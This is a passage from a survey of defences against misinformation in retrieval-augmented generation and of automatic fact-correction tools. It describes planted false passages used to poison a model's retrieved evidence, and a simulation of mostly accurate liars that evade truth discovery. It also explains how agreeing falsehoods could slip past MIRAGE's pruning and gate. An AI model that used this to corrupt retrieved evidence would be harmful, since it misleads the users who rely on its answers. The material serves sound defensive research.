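This reasoning depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and it can backfire when the system has only one fact to compare. If the system has only the five sentences about Alder's founding, 1838 starts with the most votes, so the system treats it as true. Sentences 4 and 5 are independent records that both give 1836, but they now appear to share a mistake, and the system concludes that one of them is probably a copy. At these settings, ignoring differences in accuracy, 1836 drops from two votes to about 1.2, while 1838 ends up with about 2.5.

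The system could correct this if it had more facts from the same sources. For example, if the two guides also gave the same wrong names for several college presidents, the copying would become clear. Some sources record copying directly. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that Twitter's record of who follows and retweets whom can replace guesses about which users depend on one another. The survey adds that shared mistakes are poor evidence of copying when the copied source is accurate, because it has few mistakes to copy.

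Deliberate deception is harder to detect. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues added groups of liars to 25 other sources and measured how many liars it took to change an answer. Even 1,000 sources that copied everything from one liar could not change an answer. But four sources could change one answer if the original liar was accurate about everything else and the copiers filled in a fifth of their answers at random. Changing five answers with this strategy took more than 700 sources. So a network that republishes the same articles everywhere is fairly easy to discount, but one that is usually accurate and lies about a single point is much harder to discount.

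### MIRAGE: comparing the retrieved passages

A RAG system usually has a few passages about one question and no record of how accurate their sources were on other subjects. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation, based on the idea that true claims tend to agree across sources while false ones tend to contradict one another.

MIRAGE retrieves 20 passages and treats every sentence as a claim. It then builds a graph, a network in which the claims are points and links show which claims support or contradict each other. To save time, it compares two claims only if they come from different passages and share at least 62% of the words in the shorter claim. An NLI model estimates the probability that one claim entails the other and the probability that they contradict each other. These give each link two weights:

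$$w^{\text{supp}} = \max(0,\ 2p_{\text{entail}} - 1), \qquad w^{\text{contr}} = p_{\text{contr}}$$

The link counts as support or contradiction, depending on which has the larger weight. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the eight claims from the best-matching passages by adding words such as "myth", "false" and "retraction" to each claim.

Each claim *c* then gets a score:

$$s(c) = \ln(1 + n(c)) + 0.5 \cdot \text{trust}(c) + 0.3 \cdot r(c)$$

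Here *n(c)* is the number of claims that support *c*, *trust(c)* rates the website *c* comes from on a scale from 0.2 to 0.9, and *r(c)* measures how well its passage matches the question. The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score. Moving from the least to the most trusted kind of website adds only 0.35, so agreement affects the score more than reputation does.

Next, MIRAGE prunes the graph. It looks for the set of claims *S* with the highest total:

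$$F(S) = \sum_{c \in S} s(c) + \sum_{\text{links within } S} (w^{\text{supp}} - w^{\text{contr}})$$

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program removes claims one at a time whenever doing so raises the total.

Finally, a gate determines whether to use the remaining claims at all. They must come from at least two websites, and no more than 98% of the links between them may be contradictions. If they pass, the model receives them with their scores and sources, along with instructions to add no unverified facts, prefer higher-scoring claims, and stop if the claims conflict. If they fail, the model ignores the passages and answers from parametric knowledge, with instructions to be open about its uncertainty.

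### Four kinds of planted error

To test MIRAGE, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, alter passages from web searches in four ways.

| Kind of error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous (one plain fact changed) | The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague | It sits in Geneva |
| Conflicting (a key fact contradicted) | Delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 | They signed it in Los Angeles in 1950 |
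| Misleading (selective framing) | The hacker Kevin Mitnick spent five years in prison | He served three years after an arrest for "minor offenses" |
| Fabricated (invented details) | The America's Cup trophy has the nickname "Auld Mug" | Its nickname is "Silver Cup" |

The prompt required GPT-4o-mini to change at least one checkable fact in every passage, including the misleading ones. Mitnick's sentence, for example, is wrong in the altered version. The test therefore can't show whether MIRAGE would catch a passage that misleads using only true statements.

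Models then wrote long answers to questions from four collections. The table gives their average VeriScore, which combines support and coverage. GPT-5-mini is a 2025 model.

| Passages | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | – | 70.3% | – |
| All original | 85.3% | 87.6% | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| Half altered | 53.9% | 83.4% | 54.4% | 80.5% |
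| All altered | 39.9% | 78.0% | 37.7% | 73.7% |

MIRAGE recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when half the passages were false. It also beat ten other defences on every collection. When all the passages were false, each of those ten defences scored lower than the same model with no passages.

When all passages were altered, however, the gate blocked every question, so the 78.0% measures what GPT-4o-mini could write from parametric knowledge. Eletter and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 75.9% scored without retrieval to the fallback prompt's more cautious instructions, not to better use of evidence. With half the passages altered, the gate blocked 51.4% of questions, so parametric knowledge contributed to that result too.

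### What if the falsehoods agree?

GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so two false passages about the same subject would usually contain different errors. This helps MIRAGE, because differing errors get little support and may contradict one another. But Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

The Alder corpus shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the five sentences come from five .com websites and match the question equally well. To make the comparison easy, suppose also that they all use the same wording, "Alder College was founded in…", followed by 1838 in three cases and 1836 in two. If every link has a weight of 1, pruning would give these totals:

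| Claims kept | Total F(S) |
|---|---|
| All five | 5.4 |
| Only the two that give 1836 | 3.5 |
| Only the three that give 1838 | 7.9 |

MIRAGE would remove both true claims. The three false ones would pass the gate because they come from different websites and don't contradict one another. On this corpus, the method amounts to a majority vote because it can't recognize copies.

With the original wording, MIRAGE would miss the conflict for another reason. The program would never compare the two dates, because no sentence that gives 1838 shares more than a third of the shorter sentence's words with one that gives 1836. It would compare sentences 1 and 3, since sentence 1 contains all six words of sentence 3, and would probably find that they support each other. MIRAGE would then keep all five claims and score sentences 1 and 3 higher than the charter. The search for counter-evidence might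 still turn up the charter, or the model might detect the conflict and follow its instruction to stop.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about how the gate detected the false passages. When all passages were altered, removing the rule about two websites cut the average score from 78.0% to 57.3%, while removing the limit on contradictions cut it only to 74.2%. The number of websites should not have changed, since the altered passages were versions of the same search results. Pruning can't easily explain the difference either, because in a sample of 30 questions it left about 41 claims per question whether the passages were original or altered.

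The perfect blocking rate probably arose because the altered passages had lost their web addresses. MIRAGE labels any passage without an address "unknown", so a whole set of them would count as one website and fail the gate. Eletter and colleagues do not say whether the altered passages kept their addresses, but they told GPT-4o-mini not to include any in the text. If the addresses were missing, the rate reflects their absence more than detected falsehoods, whereas real misinformation usually has an address.

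The fallback is only as good as the model's knowledge. On a collection of biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5% with the original passages. When all the passages were altered, it scored 61.9% with MIRAGE and 22.7% with no defence. A model would probably have no reliable information about Alder's founding date, so its best response would be to state this, as the fallback prompt encourages.

### Other signals to trust

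ReliableRAG, from August 2026, uses the model's knowledge earlier in the process. It splits documents into triples, short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). A language model rates each triple's credibility from what it already knows. The system then combines that rating with a measure of how relevant the triple is to the question:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.4 \times \text{relevance} + 0.6 \times \text{credibility}$$

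ReliableRAG links the most reliable triples into chains, which helps with questions that require several facts. One question was about which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as its mascot under a handshake deal with Walt Disney. A planted document had Mickey Mouse as the subject of the deal, but ReliableRAG selected the triples about Donald Duck and answered correctly.

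Jiang and colleagues compared ReliableRAG with methods that use credibility scores for whole documents. One puts the scores in the prompt, and another, CrAM, reduces the model's attention to low-scoring documents. The table shows the share of 1,000 questions that Llama3-8B, a small 2024 model, answered exactly correctly when each question came with one false document. For the middle column, the researchers supplied correct labels for reliable and unreliable documents. For the last column, the model GLM-4-Flash rated credibility without those labels.

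| Method | Correct labels supplied | Credibility rated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |

Without any defence, Llama3-8B answered 19.3% of questions correctly, compared with 49.9% when there was no false document. The last column is the better guide to actual use, where nobody supplies correct labels. ReliableRAG beat simply putting scores in the prompt by only 1.8 percentage points on these questions, but by 6.5 and 4.2 points on two other collections.

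GLM-4-Flash was much better at rating documents than single facts (triples). Given one reliable and one unreliable document, it would score the reliable one higher about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. For triples, it would do so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 67% probably understates its ability, because the false documents also contained true facts, which the test counted as unreliable. GLM-4-Flash had also written the false documents, so it might do better or worse on falsehoods written by others.

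ReliableRAG would have little basis for choosing between Alder's two possible founding years. If the model had never learned the correct year, it might rate both as equally credible. The choice would then depend on relevance, which would probably favour 1838, as it did in ModQGA.

Credibility-aware generation, a 2024 method by Pan and colleagues, instead trains a model to use credibility labels attached to its documents. The labels come from outside the model, so it could favour the charter without knowing anything about Alder if somebody had labelled the charter as more credible. In the same test by Jiang and colleagues, the trained model's answers exactly matched the correct answers for only 5.8% of questions, even with correct labels. This low score doesn't show that the model ignored the labels, because it tended to add long explanations, which exact matching counts as errors.

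In MADAM-RAG, which Wang and colleagues introduced with the RAMDocs test set in 2025, copies of a model debate the answer. Each copy reads one document and proposes an answer. The copies then see one another's answers and can defend or revise their own over several rounds, before another model combines the results. Debate could help with Alder if it showed that a charter is better evidence than an alumnus's recollection, but three of the five copies would start by defending 1838.

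Debate also has little correct information to draw on if every document is false. In tests by Eletter and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with MADAM-RAG averaged 61.9% when half the passages were altered, compared with 53.9% for the undefended model. When all the passages were altered, it scored 39.7%, no better than the undefended model. However, these tests used long answers, and MADAM-RAG was built mainly to find short answers to ambiguous questions.

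| Method | What it trusts | When it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The number of sources | Sources copy one another |
| Truth discovery | Accuracy on other facts, with a discount for copying | Each source gives only a few facts |
| MIRAGE | Agreement between passages, then parametric knowledge | Falsehoods agree, or the subject is obscure |
| ReliableRAG | The model's knowledge of each fact | The fact is obscure or new |
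| Credibility-aware generation | Labels attached to documents | The labels are wrong |
| MADAM-RAG | The outcome of a debate between documents | Most or all documents are false |

### Who rates the sources?

Critics of source ratings object that the ratings build in the biases of whoever makes them. This can easily happen even without any political intent. MIRAGE, for example, gives 0.90 to addresses that contain "wiki", 0.80 to .gov and .edu sites, 0.70 to addresses with the names of certain major news organizations, 0.50 to .com sites and 0.20 to forums.

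By these rules, a fan wiki about a television series gets 0.90, while the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gets 0.50 because its address ends in .com. An American university gets 0.80, but a British one whose address ends in .ac.uk fits none of the listed categories. The examples of news organizations are *The New York Times* and Reuters, so a reliable local paper in another country could get a much lower rating.

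One reply is that ratings can be useful as a minor factor. In MIRAGE, a single supporting claim outweighs the largest possible difference between two websites' ratings, so a bad rating seldom decides the outcome alone. But it can break a tie, and obscure facts often have only one source on each side.

Schuster and colleagues found that models favour some kinds of source without being told to, so removing explicit ratings would not remove bias either. People can at least inspect a published list of ratings and correct it. I think this is the strongest reason to prefer explicit ratings, though it helps only if somebody maintains the list.

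Another approach is to rate sources by their accuracy instead of their reputation. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages from how often their facts were correct, without using links from other pages. They used 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web. Because the programs sometimes misread a page, the method also had to separate extraction errors from errors on the page itself.

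Rating sources by the accuracy of their facts avoids the need for a list of favoured outlets, but a system still has to estimate which facts are correct. If it relies on agreement between sources, a widely copied mistake can lower the rating of the few pages that get the fact right.

The other main objection is that good sources also make mistakes. In the bookshop study by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, the ten shops that others seemed to copy most often were mainly large, but a vote among those ten gave the right authors for only 58% of books. Their method estimated that Powell's Books, a well-known American bookseller, was right about 55% of the time. Fame was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, which supports rating sources by how accurate their facts are.

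But even an accurate rating is only an average. A source that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one fact in 20, and its high rating makes a system more likely to accept those errors. The simulated liars who told the truth about everything else exploited this. The usual remedy is to let several independent sources overrule a trusted one, as truth discovery does, but this works only when several such sources cover the same point.

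Rating the website might not help in Alder's case. The college could have put both its charter and the alumnus's 1974 letter on its own .edu site, and MIRAGE would rate both 0.80. A system would have to read the documents to find out that only the charter dates from the time in question.

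## Where should the check sit, and what should follow a failed check?

While a system is reading its sources, it can easily find out who wrote each document and when, but this information may be gone once it has written a claim such as "founded in 1838". The position of a check therefore affects what it can find and what anyone can still do about a mistake.

### Before, during or after writing

| Position of the check | Information available | Information missing | Errors it misses |
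|---|---|---|---|
| On the corpus, before writing | Whole documents, with authors, dates and rival values | Which facts the text will use | Anything the writing step gets wrong |
| On selected facts, during writing | Each chosen fact, plus its source and rivals if the system kept them | The rest of the text | Later changes of wording, and false impressions that several sentences create together |
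| On the finished text | The exact wording that readers will get | Sources, dates and rival values, unless the system saved them | Dropped hedges, and conflicts that nobody recorded |

Checking a whole corpus saves work only if enough texts share it. Suppose a checker compares each statement with five passages of outside evidence. The average college corpus in the text fact transfer experiments has about 530 sentences, so checking all of it takes about 2,650 comparisons. Checking the 20 facts in one text takes 100, whether during or after writing. Checking the whole corpus therefore takes fewer comparisons only if the system uses it for at least 27 texts. A research agent that collects new documents for every report would use each corpus only once, so checking the whole corpus would take more work.

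The gate that Khan and colleagues tested and MIRAGE, the defence by Eletter and colleagues, both check before writing.

Checking during writing can stop one mistake from leading to another. *Ever* (2023) describes a system that checks each sentence as soon as a model has written it. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) reports that about 37.6% of answers in its tests contained inaccuracies caused by earlier mistakes in the same answer. In its system, a second model checks new words while the first continues writing.

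Correcting a claim after the text is written can leave a conclusion that depended on it unchanged. In an example from *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a model had written that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. An automatic corrector found that he has four fingers on each hand and changed the number, but left the conclusion as it was.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) compared positions for the check in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer looked for inconsistencies. Only the researcher had the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output and tested three arrangements with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

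| | No check | Check at the end | Check after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

These results understate how well an end check could work. The end check could flag a wrong number but not correct it, so the 2.3-point difference in survival is probably due to chance. An end check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better. All the checks also compared figures with known correct values, which nobody has for a contaminated corpus.

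Another of their experiments is more informative about where the check should sit. GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without the correct values, and flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. In one example, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs becomes "an 8.3% increase", and then part of a sentence about supply chain problems. By that stage, a checker has to work backwards through a calculation to find the original mistake.

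Most of the benefit came from the check at the first handoff, which caught 75.4% of the wrong numbers. All three checks together caught 76.9% and added only about 0.9 seconds per report. The consistency score was lower because, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong number without putting in the right one, which left a gap. The evaluator had no access to the true figures, so it could rate a smooth report with a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

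Early checks can't replace a check on the finished text, because the writing step can still go wrong. A system might approve 1836 and then write 1863, or fail to replace Birch College's 1901.

*StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds a final check into a tool for composing emails by voice. The tool asks the user questions, writes a draft and compares it with the answers. It labels each problem as missing, inconsistent, inaccurate or unsupported, and points to the relevant answer. Another step rewrites only the flagged parts, and the cycle repeats up to ten times by default. This added at most seven seconds for short drafts. The tool treats the user's answers as true, so the check would preserve a user's mistake.

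Using a different model for the final check may help. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model checking its own writing can repeat the bias that caused the original mistake.

It is probably best to check the selected facts early, save each one with its source, date and any conflicting values, and compare the finished text with that record. The final comparison then takes little work, and an editor who doubts a figure can see where it came from.

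### Replacing a fact automatically

When a check fails, replacing the wrong fact with the right one does the least damage to the text, and researchers have tried to automate this for years. The 2019 system by Shah and colleagues could rewrite a sentence to match a claim, but someone had to supply the claim, and the system assumed the sentence needed changing.

Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, removed both requirements. Their system corrects a claim in three steps:

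1. It retrieves two passages from Wikipedia.
2. A "masker" blanks out the words that seem to conflict with the passages.
3. A "corrector", a small T5 language model, fills the blanks using the passages.

Few examples of false claims paired with corrections were available, so the corrector was trained on ordinary fact-checking data. It learned to restore blanked-out words in claims using the evidence. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the corrector should fill the blank with the fact from the evidence instead of the original words.

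People judged 200 outputs from each version. The best version trained this way produced satisfactory corrections 40.0% of the time. A version trained on real corrections reached 68.9% with hand-picked evidence, but only 48.9% with evidence it retrieved itself.

The errors show how much the correction depends on the first two steps. In the claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the masker blanked out almost everything except the wrong year, so the corrector could not fix the year. When the evidence did not name the right television channel, the system changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV", which is safer but much less specific. It also turned a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign into one about her date of birth.

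RARR, the 2022 corrector by Gao and colleagues, works on whole passages and requires no special training. A large language model, PaLM, writes questions about everything in the passage that needs checking. For each question, RARR searches Google and keeps the most relevant extract. PaLM then checks whether the passage and the extract imply the same answer. If they don't, it edits the passage to agree with the extract, changing as little as possible. RARR also returns up to five extracts so a reader can look up the evidence.

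Gao and colleagues measured how many sentences the evidence supported and how much of the original survived. Their preservation score is:

$$\text{preservation} = \text{intent} \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{character edits}}{\text{characters in the original}},\ 0\right)$$

*Intent* is 1 if a human judge thinks the revision fully keeps the original purpose, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for passages PaLM wrote to answer factual questions. Both correctors used the evidence RARR found.

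| Corrector | Sentences supported, before and after | Passages that kept their intent |
|---|---|---|
| Thorne and Vlachos | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |

The older corrector gained more support partly by cutting passages down to one sentence, because it was trained on single sentences. RARR's smaller edits are much better suited to text fact transfer, where the wording has to stay the same.

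*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, FIDES, that starts with claims instead of questions. A model first splits an answer into single facts that make sense alone. FIDES searches Bing for each fact, edits the answer if the evidence conflicts with it, and then groups the evidence by sentence.

FIDES averaged 0.676 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.485 for RARR, on a 0-to-1 score that combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the evidence is useful. Its advantage came mainly from finding better evidence. Editing barely changed the support score, which fell from 0.801 to 0.799 on one set of questions and rose by less than 0.02 on two others.

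Yan and colleagues also report "abnormal editing" rates ranging from 20% for Llama 3 70B to 43.75% for GPT-3.5. These are probably the share of test results that got worse after editing, rather than the share of individual edits that were bad. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones presumably edit more reliably.

### How a corrector makes a true sentence false

The main problem is that these correctors accept their evidence uncritically, and better editing would not solve it. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a passage correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV and changed NBC to MeTV. The page was accurate, but it was about where to watch reruns, not where the series originally aired.

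False evidence is more dangerous because a corrector can interpret it correctly and still introduce an error. Suppose a text correctly says "Alder College was founded in 1836." RARR generates a question about the founding date and keeps only the most relevant extract, which is probably "Alder College was founded in 1838." It then detects the disagreement and changes the correct year to 1838.

This correction scores very well on RARR's own measures. The sentence goes from unsupported to fully supported, and its preservation score is 0.97 because only one of its 34 characters has changed. If another question then retrieved the charter, RARR might change the year back. It handles extracts one at a time, so the last extract that contradicts the sentence determines the final version.

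Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR does not address conflicting evidence. They suggest that some uses may need a stricter rule that also rejects any claim a source contradicts. Under that rule, a system that found both dates would approve neither.

Automatic correction reduces the number of false claims only if it fixes more of them than it creates. If a share *f* of claims is false, and the corrector fixes a share *c* of those but spoils a share *h* of the true ones, it helps only when:

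$$f\,c > (1-f)\,h$$

If 10% of claims are false and the corrector fixes half of them, it does more harm than good when it makes more than 5.6% of the true claims false. If only 2% are false, the limit drops to about 1%.

*Factcheck-GPT* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested several early checkers on claims from ChatGPT's answers. Only 40% of the claims that the best checker labeled false were actually false. A corrector that changed every claim labeled false would therefore have altered more true claims than false ones.

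Gao and colleagues directly measured how correction affects accuracy by having PaLM extract short answers from passages before and after RARR revised them. Accuracy improved by roughly 5% on factual questions. On yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, it fell by up to 2.6% with the correctors they tested, which they suspect was partly due to misleading search results.

### Other responses to a failed check

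A system should replace a claim only if it has good evidence for the new one, because failing to confirm the original is a reason to doubt it but not to prefer another.

Suppose a text says "Alder College has a wooded campus of 140 acres." That figure comes from a college guide, but the county's land records give 104. The table shows the possible responses. The last column gives the character-level part of RARR's preservation score, where 1 means no change.

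| Response | Result | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "Alder College has a wooded campus of 104 acres." | 0.96 |
| Delete | "Alder College has a wooded campus." | 0.72 |
| Hedge | "Alder College has a wooded campus of perhaps 140 acres." | 0.83 |
| Attribute | "Alder College has a wooded campus of 140 acres, according to a college guide." | 0.36 |
| Report the disagreement | "Alder College has a wooded campus of 140 acres, according to a college guide, or 104, according to the county's land records." | 0 |
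| Withhold the text | Nothing | – |
| Send it to a person | The text waits for a decision | – |

Replacing 140 with 104 keeps the style and the precision, but if 104 is wrong, readers get no warning. Deleting the figure is safe as long as the rest of the sentence makes sense without it, though readers won't know anything is missing. Adding "perhaps" barely changes the style, but it doesn't explain the doubt and may make 140 sound likelier than it is.

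Attribution keeps the exact figure and lets readers judge the source. But many readers will remember "140 acres" and forget the guide, and attributing the figure would be misleading when there is already strong reason to reject it. Reporting the disagreement is the most informative response when the evidence is balanced. But it gets the worst score, and RARR would discard the edit because it rejects changes of more than 50 characters.

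Withholding the whole text makes sense if its main point is false, as with the articles Khan and colleagues tried to prevent, but it would be excessive if the only problem were one doubtful acreage figure.

In practice, people who correct texts use several of these responses. Wang and colleagues let annotators replace part of a claim, delete part of it, or delete all of it. The annotators deleted 16 sentences from 94 ChatGPT answers. Twelve were complete inventions, such as "Trump was the second black president", and the other four lacked enough evidence.

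People also don't reliably prefer the correction that stays closest to the original wording. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 lists of corrected claims and had them rewrite the 61 answers that contained errors. ChatGPT's versions were closer to the original wording, but human raters chose GPT-4's 43 times and ChatGPT's 23 times. The raters put accuracy first, then style and fluency. They might have chosen differently for text fact transfer, where keeping the wording is part of the task.

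### What readers make of caveats

Editors may avoid caveats for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of figures.

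This suggests using a numerical range where one makes sense. A range wouldn't suit Alder's campus, because "between 104 and 140 acres" implies that any figure in between is possible, when the choice is between two records.

Caveats can also make readers more careful. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. An encyclopaedia or college guide would normally have to use impersonal phrases.

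Expressing doubt can also backfire. In a 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues found that people became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them. Readers may take "unsure" to mean that a claim has a fair chance of being true. Explaining the reason for the doubt might avoid this, but these three studies did not test sentences like the ones about Alder's campus.

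### When a person decides

Having a person review doubtful claims takes a lot of time, and automatic tools remove only part of the work. When Wang and colleagues first tried checking texts by hand, one annotator took more than four hours to check a text of about 400 words and 20 sentences. Searching for evidence took the most time.

They then built a tool that split answers into claims and found five passages of evidence for each claim. Checking an answer, which averaged just over three sentences, now took 15 to 30 minutes, or roughly 5 to 9 minutes per sentence. Checking by hand had taken at least 12 minutes per sentence, but the texts were different, so the comparison is rough.

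The tool's evidence was enough to settle 439 of 661 claims. The annotators had to search for evidence themselves for the other 222, and still could not settle 30 of them. About 62% of the passages the tool found were irrelevant. The tool helped less with false claims, which most needed attention. Almost half of them (76 of 159) required a manual search, compared with about a third of all claims.

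Annotators took about 20 minutes to judge the evidence for each answer, or nearly three minutes per claim. At that rate, checking three flagged claims would take a person about nine minutes, and probably longer, since flagged claims tend to be harder. That may be reasonable for a published reference work but not for a chatbot that answers millions of questions. The annotators were students and researchers who knew the field, so professional fact-checkers might work differently.

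### Wikipedia's rule of verifiability

Wikipedia's editors face similar decisions, and the site's rules don't require them to establish what is true. Under its verifiability policy, which for years used the phrase "verifiability, not truth", readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source. Anyone who adds a statement that others are likely to challenge must cite a source that directly supports it. If they don't, other editors may remove the statement.

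When reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to describe the significant views in proportion to their prominence in those sources. So the usual responses to a failed check are to find a source, delete the claim, or attribute each competing version to its source.

An automatic system could adopt much of this. It would have to show that a source supports each claim and that the source meets a published standard, and another person could check both. By default, it would remove any claim without a source rather than guess.

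The rule can still produce the wrong date for Alder College. The two college guides that give 1838 are published and might count as reliable, but the farmer's unpublished diary would not. Editors could cite a published copy of the charter to show that the trustees signed it in May 1836, but Wikipedia's ban on original research would stop them from using it to make a new argument that the guides are wrong. They could still agree to leave the founding date out, since an article doesn't have to include every statement that has a source.

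Verifiability also fails when a source has copied from Wikipedia. In 2009, somebody added a false "Wilhelm" to the first names in the Wikipedia article on the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg. News outlets copied the names, and Wikipedia editors then used one of the news articles as evidence that "Wilhelm" was real. Editors could have caught the mistake by checking the edit history, which showed that the name was added before that news article appeared.
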